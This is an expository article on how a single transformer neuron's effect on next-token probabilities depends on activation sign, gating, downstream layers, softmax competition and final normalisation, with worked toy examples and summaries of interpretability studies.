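# How the effect of an individual transformer neuron depends on its context and downstream processing

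## What a neuron writes and how its effect is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It contains many small units called neurons; the twelve-layer version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 36,000 of them. At each token position, a neuron computes a single number. The model multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to a running total, which is the only way the neuron affects the rest of the model. Training sets the vector, and the prompt doesn't change it. Even so, a neuron's effect on the prediction often varies with context. The same neuron can make a token such as "tea" more likely in one context and less likely in another. The reasons lie partly in the neuron, partly in the rest of the network and partly in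 how the researcher measured the effect.

### From activation to probability

The running total is called the residual stream. At each position, it starts as a vector representing the token there, and each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and write to it by adding a vector. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

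Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron, or "feed-forward") layers, which contain the neurons discussed here, work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a first weight matrix to get a long list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector the same size as the residual stream. A neuron is one entry in the list just before the second multiplication, and its activation is the value of that entry at one position in one context. In many recent models, the nonlinear step includes a gate, which for each neuron is a second computed number that multiplies the first, and activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

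The second matrix holds one vector for each neuron, its output direction v. A neuron with activation a adds a × v to the layer's output, and this contribution is called the neuron's write. The layer's whole output is the sum of the writes over all its neurons. The context sets a, and therefore the write's size and whether it points along v or in the opposite direction.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the rescaled stream with a token's u is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A token's log-probability is therefore its logit minus the logarithm of that sum. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves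 the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out. Differences between logits are safer to use. The logarithm of the sum is the same for every token, so it cancels, and the gap between two tokens' logits exactly equals the gap between their log-probabilities (their log-odds).

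Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can also calculate what a single write adds to a single token's logit:

direct logit contribution to token t = a × (v · u_t)

This leaves out the final normalisation or treats it as a fixed rescaling. A comparison between two tokens, A and B, uses u_A − u_B instead of u_t. For example, *When Context Misleads* (2026) computes a two-token attribution of this kind for neurons in a Qwen3 model, using the tokens where two competing answers first differ.

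Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "tea", (0, 1) for "coffee" and (−1, 0) for "milk". The rest of the model has brought the stream to (0, 1). The neuron's output direction is (1, −0.5), and its dot products with the three unembedding vectors are 1, −0.5 and −1, respectively.

| Activation | Write | Logits (tea, coffee, milk) | Probabilities (tea, coffee, milk) |
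|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.25) | −0.5, 1.25, 0.5 | 0.11, 0.61, 0.29 |

With the same output direction, an activation of 2 makes "tea" the most likely token, while an activation of −0.5 halves its probability. In the second row, the logit of "tea" rises by 2, but its log-probability rises by only about 1.41 because the write also increases the sum in the softmax denominator.

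### How neurons came to have labels

The dot product v · u_t is the same in every context, so anyone with the weights can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. Sorting the tokens by this value and looking at the top of the list is roughly how people came to describe neurons by the tokens they promote.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, systematically studied such lists in GPT-2 and in a sixteen-layer model of Wikipedia text. They call v · u_t the static score of a token and the activation the dynamic coefficient. They drew ten output directions at random from each layer, 280 in all, and asked graduate students to look for patterns among the thirty highest-scoring tokens of each. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. One direction in GPT-2 had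 "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers" near the top. In the Wikipedia model, the students linked 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept, against 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread; in GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. So output directions align with the vocabulary well beyond chance. The students still found no pattern for most of the top tokens in GPT-2, though Geva and colleagues think that the task is hard for people and that the count of matching tokens is too low.

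They then examined how the writes determine which token ranks first, using the ten largest writes in each layer of a larger, 24-layer GPT-2. Tokens that rose to first place and stayed there received an average direct contribution of 1.3 from those writes, and the largest single contribution averaged 8.5. Tokens that fell from first place received an average of only 0.1, with positive and negative contributions of about equal size. This suggests that a leading token usually loses its place because other tokens are raised above it, which is what "promoting" in the paper's title refers to. The exception is the last few layers, where some large writes sharply lower the leading token's score.

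Geva and colleagues also give a rule for the sign of the effect, in which the write increases the token's probability if a × (v · u_t) is positive and decreases it if negative. Ignoring normalisation, this rule is exact for the token's logit but approximate for its probability. Their derivation treats the sum in the softmax as a constant, but the write changes the other logits in that sum too. Labelling a neuron by the tokens at the top of the list also assumes a positive activation. The toy neuron above would be labelled "tea", but at an activation of −0.5 it promotes "milk" and "coffee".

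Miller and Neo found the best-known neuron of this sort while studying how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the next word. Given a prompt about someone who climbs an apple tree and picks something, the model assigned 64% probability to "an". With a lemon tree, it preferred "a". They then reran the lemon prompt repeatedly, each time setting one neuron in layer 31 to its activation from the apple prompt. Setting one particular neuron this way recovered half of the difference in logits between "an" and "a", about as much as setting the whole layer did.

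That result alone has several possible explanations. The neuron might have suppressed "a", or written in an unrelated direction that a later neuron turned into support for "an". Miller and Neo checked the weights and found that the neuron's output direction had an unusually high dot product with the unembedding of "an". Across about ten million tokens of varied text, "an" was also the model's top prediction more often when the neuron's activation was higher. The weights, the intervention and the correlation all support the conclusion that the neuron promotes "an", which is stronger evidence than most neuron labels have. Neel Nanda, who commented on the entry, objected only to the summary. He said "encoding for an" suggested that the neuron activates on the word, when the interesting finding was that it predicts the word.

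Such tidy cases are probably rare. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how neural networks compute their outputs, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated kinds of input. These researchers doubt that the neuron is the natural unit for analyzing a network. A token label can still correctly describe where a neuron writes, but it doesn't describe when the neuron writes there or what happens to the write afterwards.

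### Direct, indirect and total effect

Unless the neuron is in the last layer, later layers read the residual stream with its write included, and their outputs may change as a result.

The direct effect of a write is the change it causes in the model's output when the outputs of all later layers stay fixed. For a logit, this is the direct logit contribution. The total effect is the change when the outputs of later layers can change too, and the indirect effect is the part of that change that passes through those layers.

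We can add a later neuron to the toy model. Its activation equals the first coordinate of the stream when that coordinate is positive and zero otherwise, and its output direction is (−1.5, 0). When the first neuron's activation is 2, the first coordinate is 2, so the later neuron writes (−3, 0). The direct effect on the logit of "tea" is still +2, but the indirect effect is −3, so the total effect is −1 and the probability of "tea" falls from 0.21 to 0.09. When the first neuron's activation is −0.5, the later neuron's activation is zero, so the total effect equals the direct effect and the probability of "tea" falls to 0.11. Activations of opposite sign now both make "tea" less likely, which no list of the first neuron's top tokens could show.

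Nobody can work out a neuron's effect by hand in a real model, so experimenters measure it. To isolate the direct effect, they record the later components' outputs in one run, then hold them at those values (clamp them) while changing the neuron. To measure the total effect, they let everything after the neuron recompute. Ferrando and colleagues describe a finer version, path patching, which sends the change only along chosen routes.

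### Three ways to change an activation

All of these measurements need some change to the neuron, and experimenters make it in one of three ways.

Ablation replaces the neuron's activation with a reference value. Zero is the simplest choice, but a mean over many inputs is also common, and the choice can affect the measured effect. Because ablation removes what the neuron writes, the neuron's effect is opposite in sign to the change ablation causes. If the probability of "tea" drops when the activation is set to zero, the neuron had been raising it.

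Patching replaces a neuron's value with the value it had in another run, as Miller and Neo did with the apple and lemon prompts. The two prompts usually differ in one relevant respect. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a study of subject–verb agreement, measures success by the difference in logits between the verb that fits the original sentence and the verb that fits the altered one.

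The third way is to add a chosen signed amount, the dose, to the neuron's existing activation. Some experimenters multiply the activation instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports scaling a neuron associated with state capitals by factors between 0 and 2. Scaling this one neuron could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state ("Austin" to "Texas") in a majority of examples. Multiplying an activation *a* by a factor α is the same as adding a dose of (α − 1) × *a*, so doubling the activation adds a dose with the same sign as the activation.

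The estimates researchers use to pick neurons for testing also depend on the starting point. Let m be a measure of the output, such as a difference in logits, and let the slope ∂m/∂a be the rate at which m changes as the activation a increases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses a × ∂m/∂a as a first estimate for zero ablation, and (a_target − a_source) × ∂m/∂a for patching. If a neuron has the same slope in two contexts but its activation is positive in one and negative in the other, the ablation estimates have opposite signs, even though a small increase in activation moves m in the same direction in both.

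### Three signs

A neuron's "sign" can mean the sign of its activation, of its direct effect on a token, or of its total effect on that token's probability. People easily switch between these meanings, which causes no problems in simple cases.

For a given token, v · u_t is fixed, so the direct effect on the logit changes sign exactly when the activation does. Neither determines the total effect on the token's probability, which also depends on how later layers process what the neuron writes and on how the other tokens' logits change.

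An example from Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, shows most of the complications at once. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked the model to pick an integer from 1 to 30 and studied one neuron in layer 29. The neuron's natural activation on their chosen prompt was −9.86. They added 1.82, which raised it to −8.04, still negative. The log-odds of 17 over 23 rose by 0.403 nat (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), so by that measure the change favoured 17. Yet 17's share of the probability among the thirty candidates fell from 0.596 to 0.492, and 15 overtook it. Both results hold because 23's share, which was tiny to begin with, shrank by a larger proportion than 17's, while 15's share grew.

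Someone who reported only the first number would conclude that more activation in this neuron supports 17, and someone who reported only the second would conclude the reverse, even though the neuron, prompt and dose were the same. In other experiments the prompt also differs, and so do the neuron's natural activation and the inputs to later layers. When two of these signs disagree, or one flips between contexts, the signs alone therefore don't show what changed.

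## How context sets the sign and size of the activation

A neuron with a negative activation writes in the direction opposite to its output direction v, so v alone doesn't determine which tokens the neuron promotes. How negative an activation can get depends on the model's activation function, the nonlinear step in the middle of an MLP layer.

### Which activation functions allow negative values

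In an ungated MLP layer, each neuron has one vector of input weights. At a given token position, the neuron's pre-activation z is the dot product of those weights with x, the normalised residual stream, plus a constant in many models. The activation function turns z into the activation.

ReLU, the simplest common activation function, returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron therefore adds either a positive multiple of v or nothing, so its direct contribution to a given token's logit can never change sign.

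GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another common function, Swish (or SiLU), multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so the result has the same sign as z, but a very negative z gives a result close to zero. GELU never goes below about −0.17, and Swish never below about −0.28. An ungated neuron with either function can therefore write in the direction opposite to v, but only weakly. At z = 3 its activation is close to 3, at least ten times the size of the most negative value it can reach.

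The curves also dip at negative values of z. Swish is lowest near z = −1.28 and rises back towards zero as z becomes more negative. Raising z from −3 to −1.5 therefore lowers the activation from −0.14 to −0.27, whereas raising z from 1 to 2 increases it. An increase in a neuron's input can thus raise or lower its activation, depending on the starting value of z, which is set by the context.

### Gated neurons can write strongly in both directions

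Many recent models, including the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, use a gated function called SwiGLU. Each neuron then has two vectors of input weights, w_gate and w_in. Their dot products with x are the gate input and the linear input, and the neuron combines them as follows:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish keeps the sign of the gate input, so the activation is positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. There are four combinations:

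| Gate input | Swish of gate input | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.76 | +1.5 | +2.64 |
| +2 | +1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −0.27 | +1.5 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −1.5 | +0.40 |

If the dot product of v with the unembedding of "tea" is 1, the last column is also the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of "tea". When the gate input is +2, the neuron raises that logit by 2.64 in one context and lowers it by the same amount in another.

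When the gate input is negative, the activation can also have either sign, but its size is at most about 0.28 times that of the linear input. This limit helps in interpreting measured activations, such as the natural activation of −9.86 in the layer-29 neuron that Huang and Liu studied in Qwen3-4B. With a negative gate input, that value would require a linear input above 35, so the gate input was almost certainly positive and the linear input negative.

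The sign of a gated neuron's activation is partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing both w_in and the output direction v leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the activation and v both change sign and their product stays the same. A negative activation therefore means little unless one also knows which way v points.

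### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze used the weights to study whether a neuron strengthens or weakens directions already present in the residual stream. For every MLP neuron in twelve gated models, they computed the cosine similarity between each pair of its three weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. They treated anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero, which gave six classes. The sign of the similarity between gate and output doesn't affect the classification, because of the symmetry above.

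The shares below are for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 MLP neurons. They include the neurons that the paper labels "atypical", whose two input vectors aren't related in the way that is usual for their class.

| Class | Output compared with linear input weights | Output compared with gate weights | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | aligned | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | 34.7% |
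| Depletion | opposite | aligned | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | 54.6% |

Conditional enrichment is the most common class in which the neuron writes along a direction it also reads. Suppose that w_in and v are the same vector d, and that the gate input is +2. If the linear input is +1.5, the neuron adds 2.64 × d, which directly raises the logit of a token whose unembedding lies along d. If the linear input is −1.5, the neuron subtracts 2.64 × d, which lowers that logit. The activation and the direct effect change sign between the two contexts, but the neuron follows the same rule in both, strengthening the component along d that the residual stream already has.

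Conditional depletion neurons follow the reverse rule and weaken whatever they read along d. Both rules assume a positive gate input. When the gate input is slightly negative, conditional enrichment neurons slightly weaken d and conditional depletion neurons slightly strengthen it.

A proportional change neuron writes along the direction of its gate weights, and its linear input determines whether it adds or subtracts that direction. One example is neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B. Its output direction points away from the unembedding of "when", so negative activations promote "when" and positive ones suppress it. In about 20 million tokens of text, its activation ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. Gerstner and Schütze interpret its gate as responding when "when" is absent from the residual stream, and its linear input as tracking time-related words. Someone who looked only at its positive activations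 would call it a suppressor of "when" and miss the larger negative activations, which promote it.

The balance between strengthening and weakening shifts with depth. In all twelve models, the median similarity between neurons' linear input and output weights is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read. This share rises to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

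The class boundaries are fairly arbitrary. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and Gerstner and Schütze found no separate cluster of neurons around zero, so many "orthogonal" neurons also strengthen or weaken their inputs to some extent. Similarities close to 1 are also rare. For example, a neuron may read a direction for "Ireland" and write a related but different one for "Dublin".

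The classes also describe weights rather than behaviour on text. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) notes that a gated neuron's weights alone can be misleading if its gate input is usually negative. It also mentions later work by Gerstner and colleagues that sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening types, using mismatched pairs of input and output weights for comparison.

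Oh and colleagues' results suggest that the pattern in gated models isn't universal. They trained ungated GELU models and compared each neuron's output direction with the average direction in the stream that raises its activation. In their 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons wrote against that direction, compared with half before training. This count includes every angle over 90 degrees, so it isn't comparable with the depletion shares above. It still contrasts clearly with the early-middle layers of gated models, where the median neuron leans towards strengthening.

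### A neuron for "again" that changes direction

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B behaves very differently from what its weights suggest. Its output direction closely matches the unembedding of "again", while both sets of input weights point in roughly the opposite direction. Because the two sets are so similar, the gate and linear inputs should usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive.

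*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) checked this by running the model on about 20 million tokens and counting the four sign combinations. A positive gate input with a negative linear input was the most common, at 67.7%, so the neuron usually has a negative activation and makes "again" less likely. In the strongest examples, the next word is typically an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze had suggested in 2025 that the neuron may prevent the similar word "again" from competing with these adverbs.

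Both inputs were negative in another 17.34% of cases, which gives a small positive activation. The largest of these often occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". The neuron is a depletion neuron by its weights, but here it strengthens a direction that was already present. These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. The usual method of collecting the strongest examples of each sign would therefore have missed them.

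This interpretation rests on reading the sixteen strongest examples in each category, not on an intervention, but it shows why one label for each sign of a neuron's activation may not be enough. The 2025 paper also gives the extremes as 5.12 and −3.48, with "again" on the opposite side of the output direction, only because the weights are oriented differently. The neuron and its behaviour are the same. In the 2026 orientation, zero is higher than this neuron's usual activation, which matters when zero is the reference value in an ablation.

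### Small negative values can matter

The neuron for "again" depends on the dip in Swish. Researchers have often treated Swish as a smooth ReLU with nothing important below zero. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, using the gated models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They looked at the gate input, which they call the pre-activation because it goes into Swish.

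They chose neurons whose gate inputs had an unusual distribution. For each neuron, they collected the gate inputs over a sample of Wikipedia text, rescaled them to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and measured their Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve. This distance is roughly the amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. They called the neurons with the largest distances "Wasserstein neurons". These neurons tend to give very different values for similar inputs, and much of the difference from the bell curve is below zero.

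Kong and colleagues then set only the negative gate inputs to zero in the top-scoring neurons of each layer. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, doubled in Llama and Mistral when they did this to 2% of neurons, and in Qwen when they did it to 5%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

A rise in perplexity could mean general damage, so they also built a control with the same rise by applying the same change to the neurons with the most ordinary distributions. Matching the effect of 1% of Wasserstein neurons required changing 20% to 50% of each layer, depending on the model. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Only the change to the Wasserstein neurons caused large drops in this count, and the drops were larger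 in Llama and Mistral than in Qwen.

On eight tests of science knowledge, common sense and reading in Llama, the pattern was mostly reversed, with error rising by an average of about 11 percentage points in the matched control and about 4 points with the Wasserstein neurons changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The reversal makes it hard to argue that the Wasserstein change was simply more destructive. Llama's extra prediction errors also fell mainly on punctuation and function words, such as determiners and auxiliaries, rather than on nouns and verbs.

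These experiments are good evidence that models use the region below zero. They are weaker evidence about negative activations, because in a gated neuron a negative gate input can produce an activation of either sign. Setting that input to zero removes the whole write, including positive activations like those of the "again" neuron on "once". Kong and colleagues showed that weak writes, which a ReLU-like picture ignores, can have large effects when many layers lose them at once, but not that grammar depends on neurons writing against v.

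### How surrounding text reaches a neuron

Earlier words can affect a neuron only through x, which carries information about them from the attention layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head adds to the current position a weighted average of vectors derived from the current and earlier tokens. When the surrounding text changes, so do x and the neuron's inputs.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out this step for first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small. The difficulty is that a head's weights come from a softmax, so every token's weight depends on all the others. Gibson split each weight into a part that depends on position, a part that depends on the token, and a shared denominator. Six of the first-layer heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which tokens they attend to. For those heads, the denominator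 stays fairly stable, and treating it as a constant turns their combined influence on a neuron into a simple sum:

contribution to the pre-activation ≈ sum over tokens of (position weight × token score)

For a given current token and position, the token score is a fixed number for each vocabulary token and neuron. Gibson used "the" as the current token, halfway through the model's context window. The scores are computed from the model's weights and a single sample text that supplies typical denominators, so finding a neuron's preferences doesn't require searching a large corpus.

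Neuron 704, one of those Gibson found, separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest token scores include "UK", "British", "favour", "colour" and "Labour", and its lowest include "favor", "color", "program", "mom" and "Texas". Each nearby word from these lists shifts the pre-activation a little, and many together shift it a lot, so the pre-activation at a token like "the" can differ between a Commonwealth passage and an American one.

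Suppose a British passage brings a neuron's pre-activation to +1 and an American one brings it to −1. GELU turns these into activations of 0.84 and −0.16, so the write in the American passage points in the opposite direction and is only about a fifth as large. In a gated model, a similar shift in the linear input could reverse the write without shrinking it.

Gibson's sum leaves out what the current token and the other heads contribute to the pre-activation, so a negative contribution from the surrounding text doesn't guarantee a negative activation. The constant-denominator approximation is also less reliable for some text, because in several heads the denominator varies with the density of very common words, and programming code produces outliers. In later layers, x also contains the outputs of earlier MLP layers, so context can affect a neuron through many nonlinear steps. A list of token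 scores probably describes context's effect less well there.

### Equal activations with opposite effects

If a neuron has the same activation in two contexts, it adds the same vector to the residual stream in both, whatever inputs produced that activation. Its direct contribution to a token's logit, a × (v · u_t), is also the same, ignoring the final normalisation. If the neuron still makes the token more likely in one context and less likely in the other, the difference can't be explained by how the gate or the earlier attention layers affect its activation.

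The same applies to experiments that add a dose directly to the activation. Because the dose is added after the nonlinear step, a dose of +1 changes the neuron's write to the residual stream by exactly v, whether the activation started at −5 or +5. If that dose raises a token's probability in one context and lowers it in another, the difference must come from how the rest of the model turns the changed residual stream into a probability.

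## How the final normalisation and softmax can reverse a direct effect

The final normalisation and the softmax turn the final residual stream into probabilities, and they are the only steps that follow a neuron in the last layer. Both depend on the whole stream, not only on the neuron's write, so the same write can make a token more likely in one context and less likely in another, even if no later layer responds to it.

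### Softmax and competing tokens

Suppose that a write changes the logit of each token j by δ_j. When these changes are small, the logarithm that softmax subtracts from every logit changes by the average of the δ_j, with each token weighted by its current probability p_j. So as we add the write gradually, the log-probability of token t initially changes at this rate:

rate for token t = δ_t − Σ_j p_j δ_j

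A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average change across all tokens, weighted by their probabilities before the write. For example, suppose a neuron's write changes the logits of three tokens, A, B and C, by +1, +2 and 0. If B was more likely than C before the write, A becomes less likely even though its logit rises.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average logit change | Rate for A |
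|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.6 | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 |

The write and A's starting probability are the same in both rows, and only the split of the remaining probability differs. In the first row, most of it is on C, whose logit doesn't change. In the second, most of it is on B, whose logit rises twice as much as A's.

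The rate also equals (1 − p_t) times the difference between δ_t and the average change among the other tokens. A token's own probability therefore affects how fast that probability changes, but whether it rises or falls depends only on whether δ_t is above or below that average. These reversals are limited. The token whose logit rises most can never lose probability, and the token whose logit rises least can never gain any, so B gains and C loses in both rows. The tokens in between can gain or lose probability.

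The rate applies to very small writes. Adding the whole write takes A's probability from 0.2 to 0.27 in the first context and to 0.09 in the second. In the first context, the sign of the effect also depends on the dose, meaning the multiple of the original write that is added, because B becomes more probable as the dose grows. A's probability peaks at a dose of about 0.97, returns to 0.2 at 1.95, and falls to 0.09 at 3. Experiments at doses of 1 and 3 would therefore find opposite signs for the same neuron and prompt. Increasing the dose can make a token's probability switch from rising to falling but never the reverse, because the weighted average only goes up as the dose increases.

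Softmax can't reverse a comparison between two tokens. The log-odds of A over B fall at a rate of 1 in both contexts, whatever happens to A's probability. Huang and Liu could therefore find that 17 became more likely relative to 23 even though its own probability fell.

### Dividing by the length of the stream

Before the softmax, the model rescales the residual stream. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its Euclidean length. GPT-2's LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the entries. Both also apply learned weights, which one can fold into the unembedding.

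Let h be the final stream, ‖h‖ its length and ĥ the unit vector in the same direction. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the logit of token t is proportional to (u_t · h)/‖h‖, where u_t is the token's unembedding vector. A small write along v changes the numerator at the rate u_t · v. It also changes the length at the rate v · ĥ, which rescales every logit. Together, they give:

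logit change for token t ∝ u_t · v − (u_t · ĥ)(v · ĥ)

The constant of proportionality is positive and the same for all tokens. Normalisation effectively removes the part of the neuron's write that is parallel to the residual stream.

Suppose that ĥ is (1, 0), v is (0.5, 1) and u_t is (4, −1). The dot product u_t · v is 1, so a list of the tokens this neuron promotes would include t. But u_t · ĥ is 4 and v · ĥ is 0.5, so the logit changes by 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1. The write adds to the token's score but also lengthens the stream, and because the score is already high, dividing by the greater length lowers it by more than the write raises it. In a context where ĥ is (0, 1), the same write changes the logit by 1 − (−1 × 1) = +2.

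To get the effect on the log-probability, we put these logit changes into the softmax formula:

rate for token t ∝ (u_t · v − average of u_j · v) − (v · ĥ) × (u_t · ĥ − average of u_j · ĥ)

Both averages use the current probabilities. The first term is the competition described above. The second depends on how far the token's current logit is above or below average. This term lowers the probabilities of the leading tokens and raises those of unlikely ones if the write lengthens the stream, and does the reverse if the write shortens it.

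The two steps can also reverse the sign twice, so that the reversals cancel. Suppose normalisation turns A's logit change of +1 into −1, and the changes for B and C after normalisation are −2 and 0. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the probability-weighted average change is −1.6, so A's log-probability rises at a rate of 0.6. The raw dot product gives the right sign here, but only because the logit of B, the most probable token, fell more than A's.

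Unlike softmax, normalisation can reverse a write's effect on the comparison between two tokens. This follows from the first formula with u_A − u_B in place of u_t. If the write favours A by 1, but A already leads by 4 per unit of length and v · ĥ is 0.5, A's lead over B shrinks. Using log-odds therefore removes the reversals caused by softmax but not those caused by normalisation.

Researchers often avoid the issue by holding the divisor at its value from the original run, so that a component's contribution to a logit is a dot product. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this causes for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the shortcut's estimate. The average error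 was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The error fell to zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work with fixed divisors.

The error is probably smaller for most neurons, since a single neuron usually changes the stream's length less than an attention head does. Part of the 49% may also be an equal shift in all tokens' logits, which wouldn't affect the probabilities. Still, errors of this size could easily change the sign of a small contribution. The same rescaling is one source of self-repair, because removing a write that had lengthened the stream makes everything else in it larger after normalisation.

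### Scoring a neuron against the current state

In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) proposed a neuron score that accounts for competition between tokens. They show why it is needed with a four-token vocabulary whose probabilities are 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Adding 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises every logit, but only the first token becomes more likely. The last token's probability falls from 0.64 to 0.53 even though its logit rises, so Geva and colleagues' rule for the sign of an effect fails in this case.

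Their score for a target token t is:

importance = log p(t | state + write) − log p(t | state)

For an MLP neuron, the state is the residual stream just before the layer adds its output. Yu and Ananiadou's formula for each probability applies the unembedding and softmax to the vector without the final normalisation.

The score's sign depends on the state because the state determines the probabilities of the competing tokens. In the example with A, B and C, the same write has an importance for A of +0.32 in the first context and −0.76 in the second. The score uses a state from the middle of the network, and later layers may change which competing tokens are most probable before the final softmax. The score can therefore differ in sign from the write's direct effect on the output.

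Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on questions about languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. For each question, they picked the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons, set their weights to zero and reran the model. They did the same for seven other scores, including these:

| Neurons removed | Probability of correct token, GPT-2 Large | Probability of correct token, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
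| None | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Ten with the largest increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Ten whose write, taken alone, gives the token the highest probability | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Ten with the largest activations | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Including the state helps only slightly. More surprisingly, removing the ten most active neurons made the correct answer more likely (last row). Yu and Ananiadou suggest that strongly active neurons may be supporting competing tokens.

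The positive and negative scores also nearly cancel. For questions about capitals in Llama-7B, the scores of all MLP neurons sum to 5.1, while the positive ones alone sum to 77.6, so the negative ones must sum to about −72.5. Since there are many neurons with scores of each sign, a context that flips the sign of even a modest share of them could change the total a lot. The scores aren't strictly additive, though. Yu and Ananiadou chose log-probability partly because its changes add up better than changes in probability, but this holds less well near the end of the network, where log-probability levels off.

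*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) later used the same score to study competing answers. It gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is Leopold. In 568 such cases about people, the model preferred the correct answer 52.3% of the time and the intermediate person, here Mozart's mother Maria, 42.4% of the time. In the failures, late layers drew heavily on information stored at the word "mother". Yu and colleagues conclude that this information supports the correct answer but supports the intermediate person even more. The scores are summed over whole layers, so they don't show which neurons' effects changed sign.

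Papers use the name "log-probability increase" for different measures. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts stored in models, uses Yu and Ananiadou's formula. *NEAT* (2025) uses the name for the drop in the top token's log-probability when a neuron is ablated. If later layers recompute after the ablation, this drop is a total effect and may differ in sign from Yu and Ananiadou's score.

### Entropy neurons

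Some neurons write almost entirely in directions that barely affect any token's logit, and influence the output by changing the length of the residual stream vector. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues called them entropy neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Entropy measures how spread out the model's prediction is, and it is highest when every token is equally likely.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons whose output vectors are unusually long but have nearly the same dot product with every token's unembedding. Softmax ignores a change shared by all logits, so these neurons should have little direct effect on the output probabilities. But training penalises large weights, so such long vectors are unlikely to survive unless they help the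 model in another way.

The residual stream in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions, which they call an effective null space, with a singular value decomposition. This breaks the unembedding matrix into independent directions and gives the strength of each. When the directions are ranked from strongest to weakest, their strengths drop sharply to almost zero near the end. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

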